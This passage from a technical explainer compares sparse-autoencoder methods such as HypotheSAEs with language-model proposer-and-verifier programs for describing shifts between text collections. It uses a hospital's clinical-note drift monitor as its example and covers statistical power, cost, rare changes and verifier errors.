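A ready-made autoencoder also has a statistical advantage. Its features exist before anyone looks at the hospital's notes, so the hospital can test all of them without setting notes aside for a proposer. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 features at once this way. In the example above, a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features raises the number of notes needed from about 400 to about 690, which is still fewer than the 800 needed if half the notes go to the proposer. Carlson uses a less strict correction, which limits the chance of $k$ or more false findings, where the researcher chooses $k$.

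The labels still need checking on separate notes. Carlson warns that the labels supplied with such autoencoders are usually poor on data unlike their training data. Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder learned its features from chatbot conversations, so few of them may suit clinical notes. An autoencoder trained on the hospital's own notes avoids this problem, but if it is trained only on old notes, it may have no feature for a new disease.

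Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed many researchers in other uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the poor results mostly come from using the method to act on known concepts, and that it is much better suited to discovering unknown ones, which is what describing an unexplained shift requires. Several of these researchers also developed HypotheSAEs, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

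### Cost and accuracy compared

Verifying 60 statements on 800 notes takes 48,000 answers from a language model. An autoencoder measures all its features in one pass over each note, and the language model only has to label and check the few that differ between the collections.

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of the 60 statements HypotheSAEs produced, 45 were significant predictors on new texts, compared with at most 24 for any other method. It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. The test on speeches is the closest to a comparison of two collections, because HypotheSAEs had to describe how Republicans and Democrats differ. Its answers included "discusses illegal immigration" for Republicans and "criticizes tax breaks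 for the wealthy" for Democrats.

When Jiang and colleagues compared different chatbots' answers to the same prompts, methods that used only language models cost two to eight times as much as the autoencoder, and the differences those methods described were smaller on average when another model checked them. But these methods picked the most common proposals instead of screening each candidate on a larger sample, so the comparison provides little evidence about the verifier in Zhong and colleagues' programs. The autoencoder was relatively cheap here because the program could reuse each chatbot's features in several comparisons, so a hospital that investigates one alarm a year would save less.

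### Rare changes and mistaken verifiers

Unlike VisDiff, these programs don't need captions, so the language model can detect differences in spelling, layout or tone as well as subject matter. As with images, a small sample can still miss a rare change. Current models can process hundreds of notes at once, which allows larger samples, but if only 1% of new notes mention a new drug, a sample of 200 contains none of them 13% of the time.

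A language model can miss unusual combinations of features even when it reads every text. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with such combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered the combinations, but a language model that received all 1,000 texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed with the order of the texts.

Using a classifier to choose the texts, as in the 2022 program, makes a rare change easier to find. If notes about the new drug are the easiest to recognise as new, they will make up most of the examples given to the proposer. But if every new note also has a new header, the classifier can recognise them all by the header, and the drug may not appear in the examples.

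The verifier's mistakes can hide a real change. Suppose it flags 80% of notes that mention a fall but also flags 10% of the others. The rise from 10% to 20% then looks like a rise from 17% to 24%, and confirming it among 60 candidates takes about 1,050 notes from each period instead of 400.

The verifier's mistakes can also exaggerate a change. In the 2023 study, its validity scores were higher than the human scores in all five examples in the main text, and more than twice as high in four. For the reviews that mention legroom, the verifier's score was 0.38 and the human score was 0.16. Some of this gap is expected, because the program selected statements with high verifier scores. Across the 13 statements that passed, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.71, so the verifier is more useful for ranking statements than for estimating the size of a change.

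Even a perfect verifier can produce misleading results if the statement is badly worded. "Mentions pneumothorax" is true of a note that says "no pneumothorax". If a new template makes doctors list every condition they have ruled out, notes will mention far more diseases although the patients are no sicker. "Reports that the patient has a pneumothorax" avoids this problem, but judging it may require medical training, which the paid raters in the 2023 study did not have.

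Known changes can also obscure unknown ones. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for recorded facts about each text. If a hospital knows that more of its notes now come from the emergency department, it could use such a method to look for differences that this increase doesn't explain.

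### Prompts, notes and deployed monitors

Jiang and colleagues' comparison of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, is the closest of these applications to monitoring over time. They gave every model the same 1,000 prompts and looked for features that became more common with each generation. Newer models discussed trade-offs more often, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they began to offer personalised follow-ups. Because the prompts were fixed, the models must have caused these changes, whereas in a deployed system the users' prompts would be changing too.

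To describe shifts in the prompts, Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs themselves and found that later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. One of the 675 problems in the 2023 study compares doctors' notes on patients with and without pneumonia, but this is a known difference in diagnosis, not a shift over time.

IBM's Watson OpenScale, a product for monitoring deployed models, includes a tool that detects drift in text. To explain why it flagged a text, the tool hides one word at a time and measures how much the drift score changes. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, a model for insurance reviews received a news sentence about sleep, and the tool marked "parents" and "sleep" among the words responsible. For whole collections, the tool reports grammatical statistics, such as the number of verb phrases per sentence. It doesn't write a description of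 the shift, so staff would still have to work out what the flagged texts have in common.

None of these studies tested written descriptions on alarms from a deployed monitor, but an experiment in the 2022 study shows how a hospital could follow up on a description. The program compared spam with ordinary text messages and reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". Zhong and colleagues then gave a spam classifier ten of their own research messages that contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. A hospital can likewise edit the described feature out of a few dozen new notes and check whether the monitored model's predictions change.
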